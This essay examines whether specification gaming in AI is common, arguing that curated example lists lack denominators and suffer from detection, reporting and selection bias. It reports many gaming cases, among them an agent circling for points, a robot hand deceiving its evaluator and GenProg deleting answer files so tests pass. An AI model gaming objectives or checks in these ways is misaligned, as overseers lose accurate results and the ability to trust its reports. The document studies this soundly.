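# How often specification gaming occurs: reporting bias and base rates in the documented record

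## Why a list of examples does not give a rate

Specification gaming, or "gaming" for short, is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. This definition closely follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, though other definitions differ on borderline cases. Many sources call it "reward hacking". Krakovna and colleagues call gaming common, and in the same sentence mention around 60 examples they had collected. Whether 60 examples can support the word "common" depends on how many cases did not involve gaming.

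Many of the examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and a reward function, which the designer usually writes by hand, scores the result as a number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal version. The agent's policy π, its learned rule for choosing actions, maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. The reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each move from state s to state s′ by action a, and the return is the sum of those rewards over an episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The true objective, meaning what the designer wants, affects training only to the extent that the reward function captures it.

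A training run is one complete training of one agent, with one reward function and one random seed (the number that determines the run's chance elements). A rollout is a recorded episode of a policy acting in its environment, which researchers often watch as video. Specification gaming also occurs when the score and the goal differ in digital evolution, which breeds programs by keeping those that score well on a "fitness function".

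### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes what has become a standard example of specification gaming, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The point of the game is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with good racing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players, so a researcher who saw only the score would have recorded a success.

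OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games. Clark and Amodei do not say in how many of the other games the agent simply raced, or how many CoastRunners runs ended in the lagoon. Their only remark on frequency is that imperfect measures of what a designer wants often work well and sometimes do not.

A base rate is the share of a defined set of cases in which gaming occurs, so its denominator must include the cases without gaming. The published record generally supplies only the numerator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about automated driving, where a count of crashes does not estimate risk until someone defines the exposure, such as the miles driven. In reinforcement learning, the exposure can be very large. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents for a single study, *What Matters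 In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*

Practitioners have made claims about frequency that seem to conflict but can all be true, because each has a different unstated denominator. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, wrote that "Reward hacking is the exception" and that agents much more often settle into a poor local optimum, a mediocre habit that small changes do not improve. Earlier in the same essay he wrote that examples of misspecified reward "happen all the time". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue". Irpan was comparing gaming with other ways a run fails, whereas a daily issue is a count per working day. A group that trains 200 agents a day, with gaming in 0.5% of runs, would meet one case a day on average.

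### From a training run to a list

A case of gaming has to pass three filters before a reader can find it in a list.

A case of specification gaming can be listed only if somebody notices it. Gaming earns reward, so the reward curve that researchers follow during training rises just as it would if the system were learning the intended task. A rollout or a separate measure of the true objective may reveal the behaviour, but a rollout can also mislead. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand, trained from human feedback to grasp an object, that instead hovered between the object and the camera so that it looked to the human evaluator as if it had a grip. Detection bias is the difference between the gaming that happened and the gaming that people noticed.

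Somebody then has to write the case up. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers in that field and explains why most had never appeared in print. When a bug or a badly chosen fitness function spoils an experiment, the researcher fixes it and carries on, and the story is passed on by word of mouth or as comic relief in a talk. Surprise is also subjective and fits poorly with the tone of scientific papers. Knox and colleagues found that reward design in work on autonomous driving is similarly dominated by trial and error. Researchers write a reward function, train an agent, look at the result and revise the function, and any of those revisions may fix a case that nobody reports.

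Irpan retells a story he says he heard second-hand, about a researcher who rewarded a simulated robot hand for driving in a nail. The hand punched the nail in with its own limbs. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the next policy picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. Readers can learn about these two cases of gaming in one project because the researcher mentioned them in a talk and Irpan wrote a blog post. Reporting bias is the difference between what happened and what people chose to write up.

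Last, a collector has to find the write-up and choose to include it. Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions in response to a call and printed 32 anecdotes, which they called a "greatest hits" selection.

Epidemiologists make a similar distinction between cases lost at different stages. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) separate infections in people who never see a doctor from infections that a doctor sees but the authorities never hear about. This is useful because each loss can be measured differently. A survey of patients can show how many stayed at home, and an audit of clinics can show how many reports went missing.

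### A model with five factors

The filters fit into one line of arithmetic:

**listed cases = N × g × d × w × s**

Let N be the number of training runs and g the gaming rate, the share of those runs that end in gaming. The chance that someone notices a gaming run is d, the chance that someone writes up a noticed case is w, and the chance that a written-up case gets onto a list is s. Each chance applies only to cases that passed the previous step, so the chance that a gaming run reaches the list is d × w × s. The gaming rate is therefore g = listed cases ÷ (N × d × w × s).

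Suppose a list holds 60 cases that came from 100,000 training runs. Every number in this example is invented, including the two sets of chances in the table.

| | Open field | Silent field |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being noticed (d) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of being written up (w) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance of being listed (s) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gaming runs that reach the list | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 |
| Gaming runs implied by 60 entries | 600 | 30,000 |
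| Gaming rate (g) | 0.6% | 30% |

The same 60 entries are consistent with gaming in about one run in 167 and with gaming in almost one in three. Studying the entries more closely would not show which rate is correct, because the two cases differ only in the runs that are not on the list. The list does give a minimum for g, which is the rate if every gaming run was listed. This minimum depends on N. It is 60 ÷ 100,000, or 0.06%, for 100,000 runs, and 0.024% for 250,000.

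Uncertainty about the chances d, w and s also multiplies, so if each could be three times higher or lower than someone's best guess, the implied rate could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction. In the model, each entry also counts as one real case in one run, but a single entry may describe a reward function that hundreds of agents gamed.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the counts in public databases of AI incidents in much the same way. Raw counts combine the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, the amount of exposure, and the likelihood that people observe and report an incident, which are g, N and the product d × w × s in the notation above. A growing list is therefore no sign of a growing rate, because more training or more public interest would also lengthen it. Abraham and colleagues found a better-documented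 case in California, which requires companies testing autonomous cars on public roads to report collisions and also holds records of autonomous miles driven, so both the numerator and the denominator of a rate are available.

Where no such law applies, the chance that a case passes each step towards being reported has to be measured separately, as public health researchers have done for food poisoning. Gibbons and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,000 reported infections. If 55% of infected people who see a doctor are reported, about 1,800 saw a doctor. If 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor, about 3,000 had symptoms. If 90% of infections cause symptoms, there were about 3,300 infections.

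Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, did this with real data. They used a population survey that asked people with recent diarrhoea whether they had sought care and given a sample, and laboratory surveys that recorded which pathogens each laboratory tested for. The multiplier for missed diagnoses was 1.7 for invasive *Listeria* infection, a severe illness for which the researchers assumed that 90% of patients seek care, and 52.8 for *Campylobacter*, a common cause of diarrhoea. They estimated that food-borne *Campylobacter* causes 1.87 million illnesses a year in the United States, but even with these survey data the 90% interval ran from about 0.7 million to 3.8 million.

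Multipliers can differ even more between countries. *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* cites figures by which one reported *Campylobacter* case stood for 47 real ones across the European Union and for 40,000 in Bulgaria, with large uncertainties. That spread is much wider than the gap between one in 10 and one in 500 in the invented example. Lehman and colleagues built their collection by calling for anecdotes, which does not measure any of the steps between an incident and its report.

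### Stranger and rarer than the truth

The filters also change the mix of cases, because strange cases are more likely to pass through them than dull ones. Irpan recalls that OpenAI's post on the boat race annoyed him at first because its point seemed blindingly obvious. When he wrote his own essay, he found that the boat race made the most compelling video of a misspecified reward, and he noted that several presentations had since used it. Krakovna and colleagues also retell it.

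Much specification gaming is presumably too dull to attract much attention. Irpan's essay includes a text-summarising model from the software company Salesforce that scored highest on an automatic metric but wrote bad summaries, so the researchers used a different model.

Suppose, in a second invented example, that 900 of 1,000 gaming runs are dull and 100 are strange, and that one dull case in 100 and one strange case in four reach a list. The list then holds 9 dull cases and 25 strange ones, so strange cases make up 74% of the list but 10% of the gaming that took place. A reader who assumed that one case in four usually becomes known would multiply the 34 entries by four and infer 136 gaming runs instead of 1,000. Choosing cases because they are amusing makes typical gaming look stranger than it is, and leaving routine fixes unreported makes it look rarer. Removing the strange cases from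 the list would correct neither error, because most of the dull ones would still be missing. Retelling, by contrast, makes gaming look more common, because a person who hears about the same boat in five talks may remember five separate cases.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a proportion calculated from a list can depend on the list's sources. The registry holds 487 publicly disclosed failures and vulnerabilities of AI agents. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81, or 24%, involved real harm to someone. Leaving out the largest source raised the share to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest raised it to 40%. Because the share depends heavily on who publishes, Kumar and colleagues decline to interpret it as a risk. They also merged 115 duplicate candidates, but point out that duplicates cannot be used to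 estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found. By the same reasoning, the share of listed gaming examples that involve a simulator bug cannot be taken as the share among all cases of gaming.

### What an existence proof establishes

One verified example proves that gaming can happen with that reward function, environment and training method, so g, in the notation above, is greater than zero. That refutes the claim that agents never game a specification, and it justifies checking for the same flaw elsewhere. A varied collection also shows that there are several separate routes to gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe routes that include badly shaped rewards, simulator bugs and mistaken human feedback.

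Lehman and colleagues write that the diversity of their anecdotes highlights how "common and widespread" surprising results are. The anecdotes are good support for "widespread", since they come from more than 50 researchers working on many different systems, but they don't show that surprising results are common. If gaming occurred in one of every 1,000 training runs, a million runs would still produce 1,000 cases, enough for a diverse collection.

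Aviation has long dealt with this limit in its incident reports. In the United States, pilots and controllers can file voluntary, confidential reports with a system that NASA runs. The FAA, which regulates aviation, advises that these reports may be very effective for identifying hazards but generally should not be used to determine distributions or trends.

The same problem arises in research on deception in language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, quotes a study of a model that lied about insider trading. The researchers in that study called their single example "an existence proof" and declined to draw conclusions about likelihood. Summerfield and colleagues observe that later readers often drop such caveats, and they recommend that every striking example be reported with how often the behaviour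 occurred and in what circumstances.

They draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and such anecdotes persuaded many people that apes could learn language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The full record showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see, which undermined the claim. A full record of reward design could move the estimated rate of specification gaming in either direction, because the lists omit both the runs that went well and the gaming that somebody quickly fixed.

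## Tracing how examples reach the published lists

The compilers of two well-known collections have described how they made them, so readers can work out which cases could have been included. Lehman and colleagues gathered anecdotes from researchers in digital evolution. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, has kept a list of specification gaming examples since 2018. The 60 or so examples that Krakovna and colleagues mentioned in 2020 came from that list.

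### A call to mailing lists

Lehman and colleagues sent their call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, and everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author of the paper. Co-authorship gave researchers a reason to write up stories that would otherwise have brought them no credit. The paper printed 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, or about 36%, but this ratio is rough because several printed anecdotes combine stories from different research groups.

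The 36% reflects only the editors' choice among stories that had already been heavily filtered. A researcher had to see the call, remember the episode and think it worth sending. Some of the episodes were more than 20 years old by then. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground and got tall, rigid ones that picked up speed by falling over. People still tell that story, but a wrong sign in a fitness function that somebody corrected the same afternoon would have been much less likely to reach the organisers two decades later.

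Lehman and colleagues sorted the 32 anecdotes into four groups, and only two of the groups, misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs, are about gaming. The other two contain solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and results that resemble something in biology. In one anecdote, researchers looked for ways a damaged six-legged robot could walk, including the seemingly impossible case in which no foot touches the ground. The search found a gait in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows, which Lehman and colleagues count as a legitimate solution.

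A single anecdote can contain several cases. The anecdote about GenProg has at least three. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving patches until the software passes a set of tests. Given a faulty sorting program, GenProg made it return an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted. In another experiment, one candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave full marks to it and all the other candidates. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

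Researchers tend to treat such surprises as obstacles, so cases can disappear from the record. Lehman and colleagues' anecdote collection includes one example, in which William Punch and a group of physicists used digital evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model and tried again, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. When Krakovna later listed the case, she gave the anecdote collection as its original source, so there was probably no earlier paper to cite.

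The anecdotes seldom include the number of runs. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to raise their centre of gravity as high as possible, hoping they would jump, and "occasionally" got a tall tower that stood still. In the video game NERO, robots "consistently" evolved a wiggle that carried them up walls they should have walked around. If both words are accurate, the rate of gaming differed greatly between these two experiments in the same collection, but readers cannot calculate either rate.

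### A list made from other lists

In her 2018 post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna explained that she had combined examples scattered across several existing lists into a master list. The list had 30 entries in April 2018, and people later submitted another 20 through a public form. She estimated that she had spent about ten hours on the list by then. She credited the compilers of the earlier lists and the people who used the form with finding and summarising the cases.

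She lists a behaviour only if it is clearly a hack and not just a suboptimal solution. She also excludes behaviour that is merely surprising, which makes her list narrower than the anecdote collection. Requiring a clear hack is sensible for a list of examples, but it excludes the cases that are hardest to classify. For example, a simulated robot that shuffles because its reward slightly overvalues saving energy might count as mild gaming or as poor walking, and it would probably not get in. If mild cases outnumber blatant ones, this requirement excludes most gaming from the list.

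The list became more popular than Krakovna expected. She thought this was partly because it is fun to read about AI systems cheating in unexpected ways, and she had seen many people post their favourite examples on Twitter. She also credited the standard format and the fact that anyone could contribute. A burst of attention brought in a number of new submissions, and the examples people shared would have shown new contributors what sort of case to send.

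*Specification Gaming Examples*, a third party's copy of the list, includes the column in which Krakovna recorded who led her to each case. The copy is undated, but its newest case is from 2021. The table sorts its 62 entries by route. An entry with two credits appears only once, in the higher of the two rows.

| How the case reached the list | Entries |
|---|---|
| The collection by Lehman and colleagues | 14 |
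| Gwern Branwen, a writer who kept an earlier list | 10 |
| Alex Irpan, Catherine Olsson or Stuart Armstrong, who had also compiled examples | 4 |
| Three of Krakovna's co-authors on the 2020 post | 7 |
| Anonymous submissions through the form | 4 |
| Other people or conference talks | 17 |
| No credit given | 6 |

Compilers of other lists supplied 28 of the 62 entries (45%). Three of Krakovna's co-authors supplied seven more, including five from Jan Leike. A case was therefore more likely to be listed if it happened near someone who knew Krakovna or already collected such stories than if the same case happened at a company with no such connection. In the five-factor model, the chance of listing (s) varies between laboratories.

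Despite its title, *Goal Misgeneralisation* is a later copy of the same list, with 69 entries, the newest from 2023. Krakovna cited over 70 examples in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, so the list has more than doubled since it began. The summary in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* gives the total as "hundreds of examples", several times the number in either copy.

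Only 29 of the 69 entries concern reinforcement learning, including five in which the agent exploited a reward model learned from human feedback. The rest come mostly from digital evolution and language models. The total of 69 therefore can't be used as the numerator of a rate for reinforcement learning, even as a minimum, without first removing the other cases.

### What the newest entries reveal about admission

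The 69-entry copy adds nine entries to the 62-entry copy and drops two. Six of the new entries involve language models. In two of these, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user and tried to persuade another that a date in December 2022 was still in the future. In a third, Meta's Galactica, a model for helping scientists write papers, made up papers that do not exist. One of the other three new entries is an image generator that responded to a request for five tigers with a picture of the words "five tigers".

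Some of these fit the admission rule poorly. In the LessWrong discussion *strongest real world examples supporting ai risk claims*, a commenter objected that the Bing cases are not clearly specification gaming, because outsiders do not know how Microsoft trained or rewarded the model. Krakovna herself told AI Impacts that separating gaming from a failure of capability in language models takes a judgment call. Galactica's invented papers could well be a failure of capability, since a model that has not learned the literature will get references wrong whatever its objective. Some of the list's growth may therefore come from a looser reading of the rule.

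The Salesforce text-summarising model, which Irpan described in his February 2018 essay, was also added late. Krakovna took two other cases from that essay, including a robot arm that was supposed to stack one Lego block on another. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. The 62-entry copy includes the flipped block but not the summarising model, although it has a case from 2021. The duller case was therefore added about three years or more after Irpan described it, even though Krakovna had already used his essay. One case does not establish a pattern, but a delay like this would be expected if amusing cases pass through the filters more easily.

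### What the compilers claim about frequency

Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming "common" on the basis of their list, and they end the 2020 post by saying that the list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem" and the number of ways an agent can game an objective. The list supports the claim about the number of ways, because each distinct entry is another way, but it supports the claim about magnitude only if "magnitude" means variety.

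The post also contains an argument that does not depend on the list. When a specification is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a weaker algorithm may miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer wanted. On this argument, gaming should become more frequent as algorithms improve if reward functions stay the same. This does not establish how frequent gaming is at any given time.

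Lehman and colleagues think that the gap between what experimenters meant to select for and what they did select for is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its practitioners. This is a claim about the share of surprises, so it could be true even if gaming is rare, for example if one experiment in 50 holds a surprise and most surprises are of this kind. It is better evidence than the printed anecdotes because it rests on the judgment of people who have also seen their own unreported experiments. But they became authors because they had a good story to tell, and colleagues with nothing to report had no reason to respond to the call.

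They also write that many researchers in the field can provide examples of evolution subverting their intentions. That could be true even if few runs involve gaming. Suppose a researcher carries out 500 training runs over several years, each run has the same independent chance of gaming, and the researcher notices every case. If one run in 100 involves gaming, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. At one run in 1,000, it is still about 39%. Almost everyone in a field could therefore have an example whether the rate per run is 1% or 30%.

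In the lists' defense, nobody made them to measure a rate. Krakovna has used hers mainly to persuade people and to classify examples. She found that people who hear a single example tend to answer that the designer could simply close that loophole, but that answer is harder to maintain after 50 different examples. A reader of *Specification gaming examples in AI* similarly valued the list as a "proof of concept" of something going wrong. The examples also helped Krakovna distinguish agents that exploit a badly designed reward, such as the boat in CoastRunners, from agents that exploit a badly implemented one. Her example of the second kind is an agent that found a bug in the arcade game Q\*bert and got close to a million points from it.

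For either purpose, 50 different loopholes are more useful than 5,000 repetitions of one, so leaving out the repetitions is good editing. The reply is right, and the compilers can't be faulted for having done a bad survey. Krakovna's later statement to AI Impacts is easier to defend than the word "common" because it doesn't require a denominator. She called the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing the examples together with cases of people gaming human systems.

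### Estimating the unseen cases from overlap

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of people, and *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* describes the principle as estimating how many people nobody observed from the pattern of overlap between lists.

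Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the two lists, m the number of cases on both, and T the true total. If the second list is a fair sample of all cases, the share of it that also appears on the first list, m ÷ n₂, should be close to the first list's share of all cases, n₁ ÷ T. Rearranging gives:

**T = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose one list of gaming cases has 50 entries, another has 40, and 20 cases are on both. The estimated total is 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100 cases. Together the lists contain 70 different cases, so about 30 would be on neither.

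Now suppose that the second compiler had copied 15 of the 20 shared entries from the first list. Those 15 matches show only that the compiler had read the first list. Without them, the second list has 25 entries of its own, 5 of which are also on the first, and the estimate becomes 50 × 25 ÷ 5 = 250. The result depends heavily on how many entries were copies:

| Entries copied | Second list's own entries | Independent matches | Estimated total |
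|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 150 |
| 15 | 25 | 5 | 250 |
| 17 | 23 | 3 | 383 |
| 19 | 21 | 1 | 1,050 |

Removing the copies only partly fixes the estimate. A compiler who has copied a case has no reason to find it again, so nobody knows how many of the 15 the compiler would have found independently. If the answer is all of them, the correct estimate is 100 after all. The estimate could therefore lie anywhere from 100 to 250, even if the rest of the method were sound.

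Krakovna's list has this problem. At least 17 entries in the 62-entry copy describe cases that are also in the anecdote collection, and 14 of them came from that collection. The list credits other sources for the remaining three, which are two exploits in Q\*bert and an evolved circuit that relied on a logic gate with no connection to the rest. An estimate based on three matches would change by a quarter if someone found a fourth, and the people who suggested those three might also have read the anecdotes.

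Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied the same fault in health records. They call a person "precaptured" when one service refers that person directly to another, because the person's appearance on the second list is not a fresh capture. Epidemiologists usually deal with related lists by adding terms for the dependence to a statistical model. Jones and colleagues show that direct referrals often violate an assumption the standard models need, and that the estimates can then be seriously biased. Krakovna's credit column in effect records the same kind of referral for examples.

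If being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, the estimated total comes out too low, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains. The review strongly recommends at least three sources, because testing for dependence between lists always takes an additional list. Someone could leave out the master list and compare the earlier lists with each other, but those may not be independent either. Krakovna credits one case to both Branwen and Olsson and another to both Olsson and Armstrong, and the credits do not show whether each compiler found the case independently.

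Other failures push the estimate up. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia that counted young people twice, sets out the assumptions that the population stays the same between counts and that researchers recognise everyone they have counted before. Movement in or out and missed matches both inflate the estimate. The population of examples did not stay the same, because the master list covers cases from the 1980s to 2023, many of them too recent for the anecdote collection. Matching is also difficult, because the 14 entries that came from the collection correspond to only 10 anecdotes. One anecdote about simulated creatures became three entries, so m depends on whether the analyst counts entries or anecdotes.

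The Cambodian researchers also worried that their outreach workers had gone to the same familiar places in both counts. Compilers of gaming examples can introduce a similar bias when they read the same blogs and enjoy the same kind of story, and correcting for copying would not remove it. Lists of 50 and 40 entries, drawn independently from 100 amusing cases, would share about 20, and the formula would give a total of about 100 however many dull cases existed. To count the dull ones, a researcher would have to choose a set of experiments before knowing which involved gaming.

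## Deciding what counts as gaming and what to count it against

To calculate how often specification gaming occurs, researchers need a test for what counts as gaming and a denominator, such as the number of reward functions or training runs. They have used at least four tests, and the same agent can count as gaming under one but not another.

### Starting from a behaviour that looks wrong

The simplest test is for an observer to watch the agent and judge whether it is cheating. Krakovna's rule for her list, that a case must be a clear hack, relies on this kind of judgment, and in *Specification gaming examples in AI* she concedes that specification gaming is a "somewhat vague category". Judging takes little effort, and it works even when nobody has written down the true objective or published the reward function. But two observers can disagree, and a rate based on one person's judgment is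 hard for anyone else to reproduce.

Knox and colleagues propose a more rigorous version, the loophole test. The researcher takes a recorded episode that contains the undesirable behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

Suppose a boat earns 1,200 points by circling in a lagoon (the numbers here are invented). If it would have earned 1,000 points in the same episode by leaving the lagoon and finishing the race, the reward function favours circling. If it would have earned 1,500, the reward function favours racing, and the agent had not learned to race. An observer could not tell from the video which case it was.

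The loophole test can also include faults too mild for a list of clear hacks. Knox and colleagues discuss a car in a racing game, from work by Jaritz and colleagues, that always steered towards the centre of the track. It therefore missed the best racing line, but the reward function explicitly rewarded keeping to the centre. Knox and colleagues count this as a learned loophole.

The test still depends on somebody noticing the behaviour and deciding what the smallest repair would be. A boat edited to finish first may earn more than one edited to finish last, so the choice of repair could change the verdict.

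### A fall in the true objective

In a third test, the researcher defines a separate score for the true objective, trains the agent on the reward alone, and records gaming if the reward rises while the true objective falls. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this with nine deliberately faulty reward functions. One rewarded the average speed of traffic where a side road joins a highway, although the true objective was short commutes and smooth driving. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, but agents with larger ones stopped their cars on the side road, which let the more numerous cars on the highway go faster. Average speed rose, but the stopped cars also made the average commute longer.

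Measuring a fall in the true objective requires a baseline. Pan and colleagues mainly compared smaller networks with larger ones. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared policies trained on the same reward under increasing optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes for reward. They scaled the true objective from 0 to 1 and measured the drop from its highest point to its value at full pressure. If the true objective peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop is 0.2.

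Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the reward does worse on the true objective than the base policy, provided the reward correlates with the true objective in the situations the base policy encounters. They require this correlation because an agent trained on the exact opposite of the true objective would do terribly, but nobody would call its reward a reasonable stand-in for the goal. They also argue that a mediocre result is not necessarily hacking, so a definition needs a threshold.

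These baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that human drivers score 60 on the true objective, and that two agents both end training with more reward than the humans would earn. The first agent's true score rises steadily from 20 to 40. Karwowski and colleagues would record nothing because the score never drops, but Laidlaw and colleagues would count the agent as hacking because it ends below the human drivers. The second agent's true score peaks at 90 and ends at 70, so Karwowski and colleagues would record the drop, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not count the agent as hacking.

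The researcher also has to choose the true objective, and two groups chose differently for the same task. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for reducing health risk but treated the patient's expected costs as the true objective. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulation but described patient health as the true objective and saving money as the faulty reward. An agent that spends more to keep a patient healthier is therefore gaming only under Pan and colleagues' choice of objective.

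### Why almost every reward could be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that requires no training at all. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which:

**J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)**

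In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true objective gives one point for each clean room. If the reward counts only the attic, the reward and the true objective form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but fewer points under the true objective. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice about each room.

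The second result no longer holds if the robot can choose at random. Suppose that under one policy the robot cleans only the attic, for an expected reward of 1 and a true value of 1. Under another, it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the reward and lowers the true value, so the pair of reward and true value is now hackable.

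The theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows how general this is. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only in two cases. Either the two functions are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or at least one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.)

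The proof is easiest to follow if policies can also depend on their earlier actions. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is trivial.

1. Some policy is then the best under both rewards, and some policy is the worst under both.
2. Mix the two by playing the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves each expected return smoothly from its minimum to its maximum.
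3. Any other policy π therefore matches one mixture, with probability α, on the first reward, and one mixture, with probability β, on the second.
4. If α were smaller than β, a mixture halfway between them would beat π on the first reward and lose to it on the second, so the pair would be hackable. The same argument works in reverse if α is larger.
5. So α must equal β for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

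Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies without memory, with a more complicated proof. The result also holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. Finite sets of policies allow other unhackable pairs. But according to *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a blog summary of the paper, these pairs exist essentially because a tiny change to a reward can leave its ranking of a finite set almost the same, so they are unlikely to help in practice.

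A designer is very unlikely to write a reward function that ranks every possible policy exactly as the true objective would. The share of reward functions that could be gamed is therefore close to 100%, and it would be just as high if no agent had ever gamed one, so it is useless as a base rate. The definition also doesn't depend on what training is likely to find. A reward function and a true objective count as a hackable pair if some behaviour has a high true value and a low reward, even if no agent would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

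In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, hacking was possible far more often than it occurred. They built their faulty rewards by blending the true reward with a second, randomly chosen one, so by the theorem almost all pairs of true and faulty rewards should have been hackable, but the true objective dropped in only 19.3% of the experiments.

Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says the formal definition covers cases where optimising the reward "strictly decreases" true performance, but the definition requires only that it could. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the same definition "particularly strict". That is true of which pairs count as safe, so pairs qualify as hackable very easily.

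Skalse and colleagues suggest making the definition more realistic by either ignoring disagreements smaller than some threshold or weighting each disagreement by the chance that it would come up in training. The weighted version would be much closer to a base rate, but estimating those chances requires training agents and seeing which disagreements come up.

### Flawed rewards, exploits and weak policies

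A reward function can be flawed before anyone trains an agent on it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small grid world. The agent's goal was to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, and it had to quench its thirst before it could eat. One participant's function gave 0.3 points for every step the agent was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that function was to stand at the water and drink forever. An agent that learned poorly might never discover that policy, in which case the reward would be flawed but no gaming would occur.

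An exploit is an agent's use of such a flaw. It succeeds if the agent collects the reward but misses the goal, and it is only an attempt if it earns no reward. A robot hand that hovers in front of the camera has made only an attempt if the evaluator is not fooled. Attempts are hard to count in classical reinforcement learning because an agent that explores at random tries nearly everything at some point. It makes more sense to count an exploit only if the trained policy keeps using it and earns reward by it. Studies of language models also need to distinguish gaming that a model learns during training from gaming that it does in use, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) does.

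A policy can also score poorly because it is weak. Booth and colleagues trained agents on the same reward function with two learning algorithms and compared their total scores on the true objective over all of training. The average was 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with the other. The second group had apparently never learned the task, so their low score is not evidence of gaming.

An ugly policy may not be a failure. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated cheetah that learned to cartwheel and did so much better than earlier versions that it broke the simulator. The cartwheel is a success if the designer wanted speed, but it may be gaming if the designer wanted a gait that a real robot could use. Human raters also do not always agree about which movements look natural.

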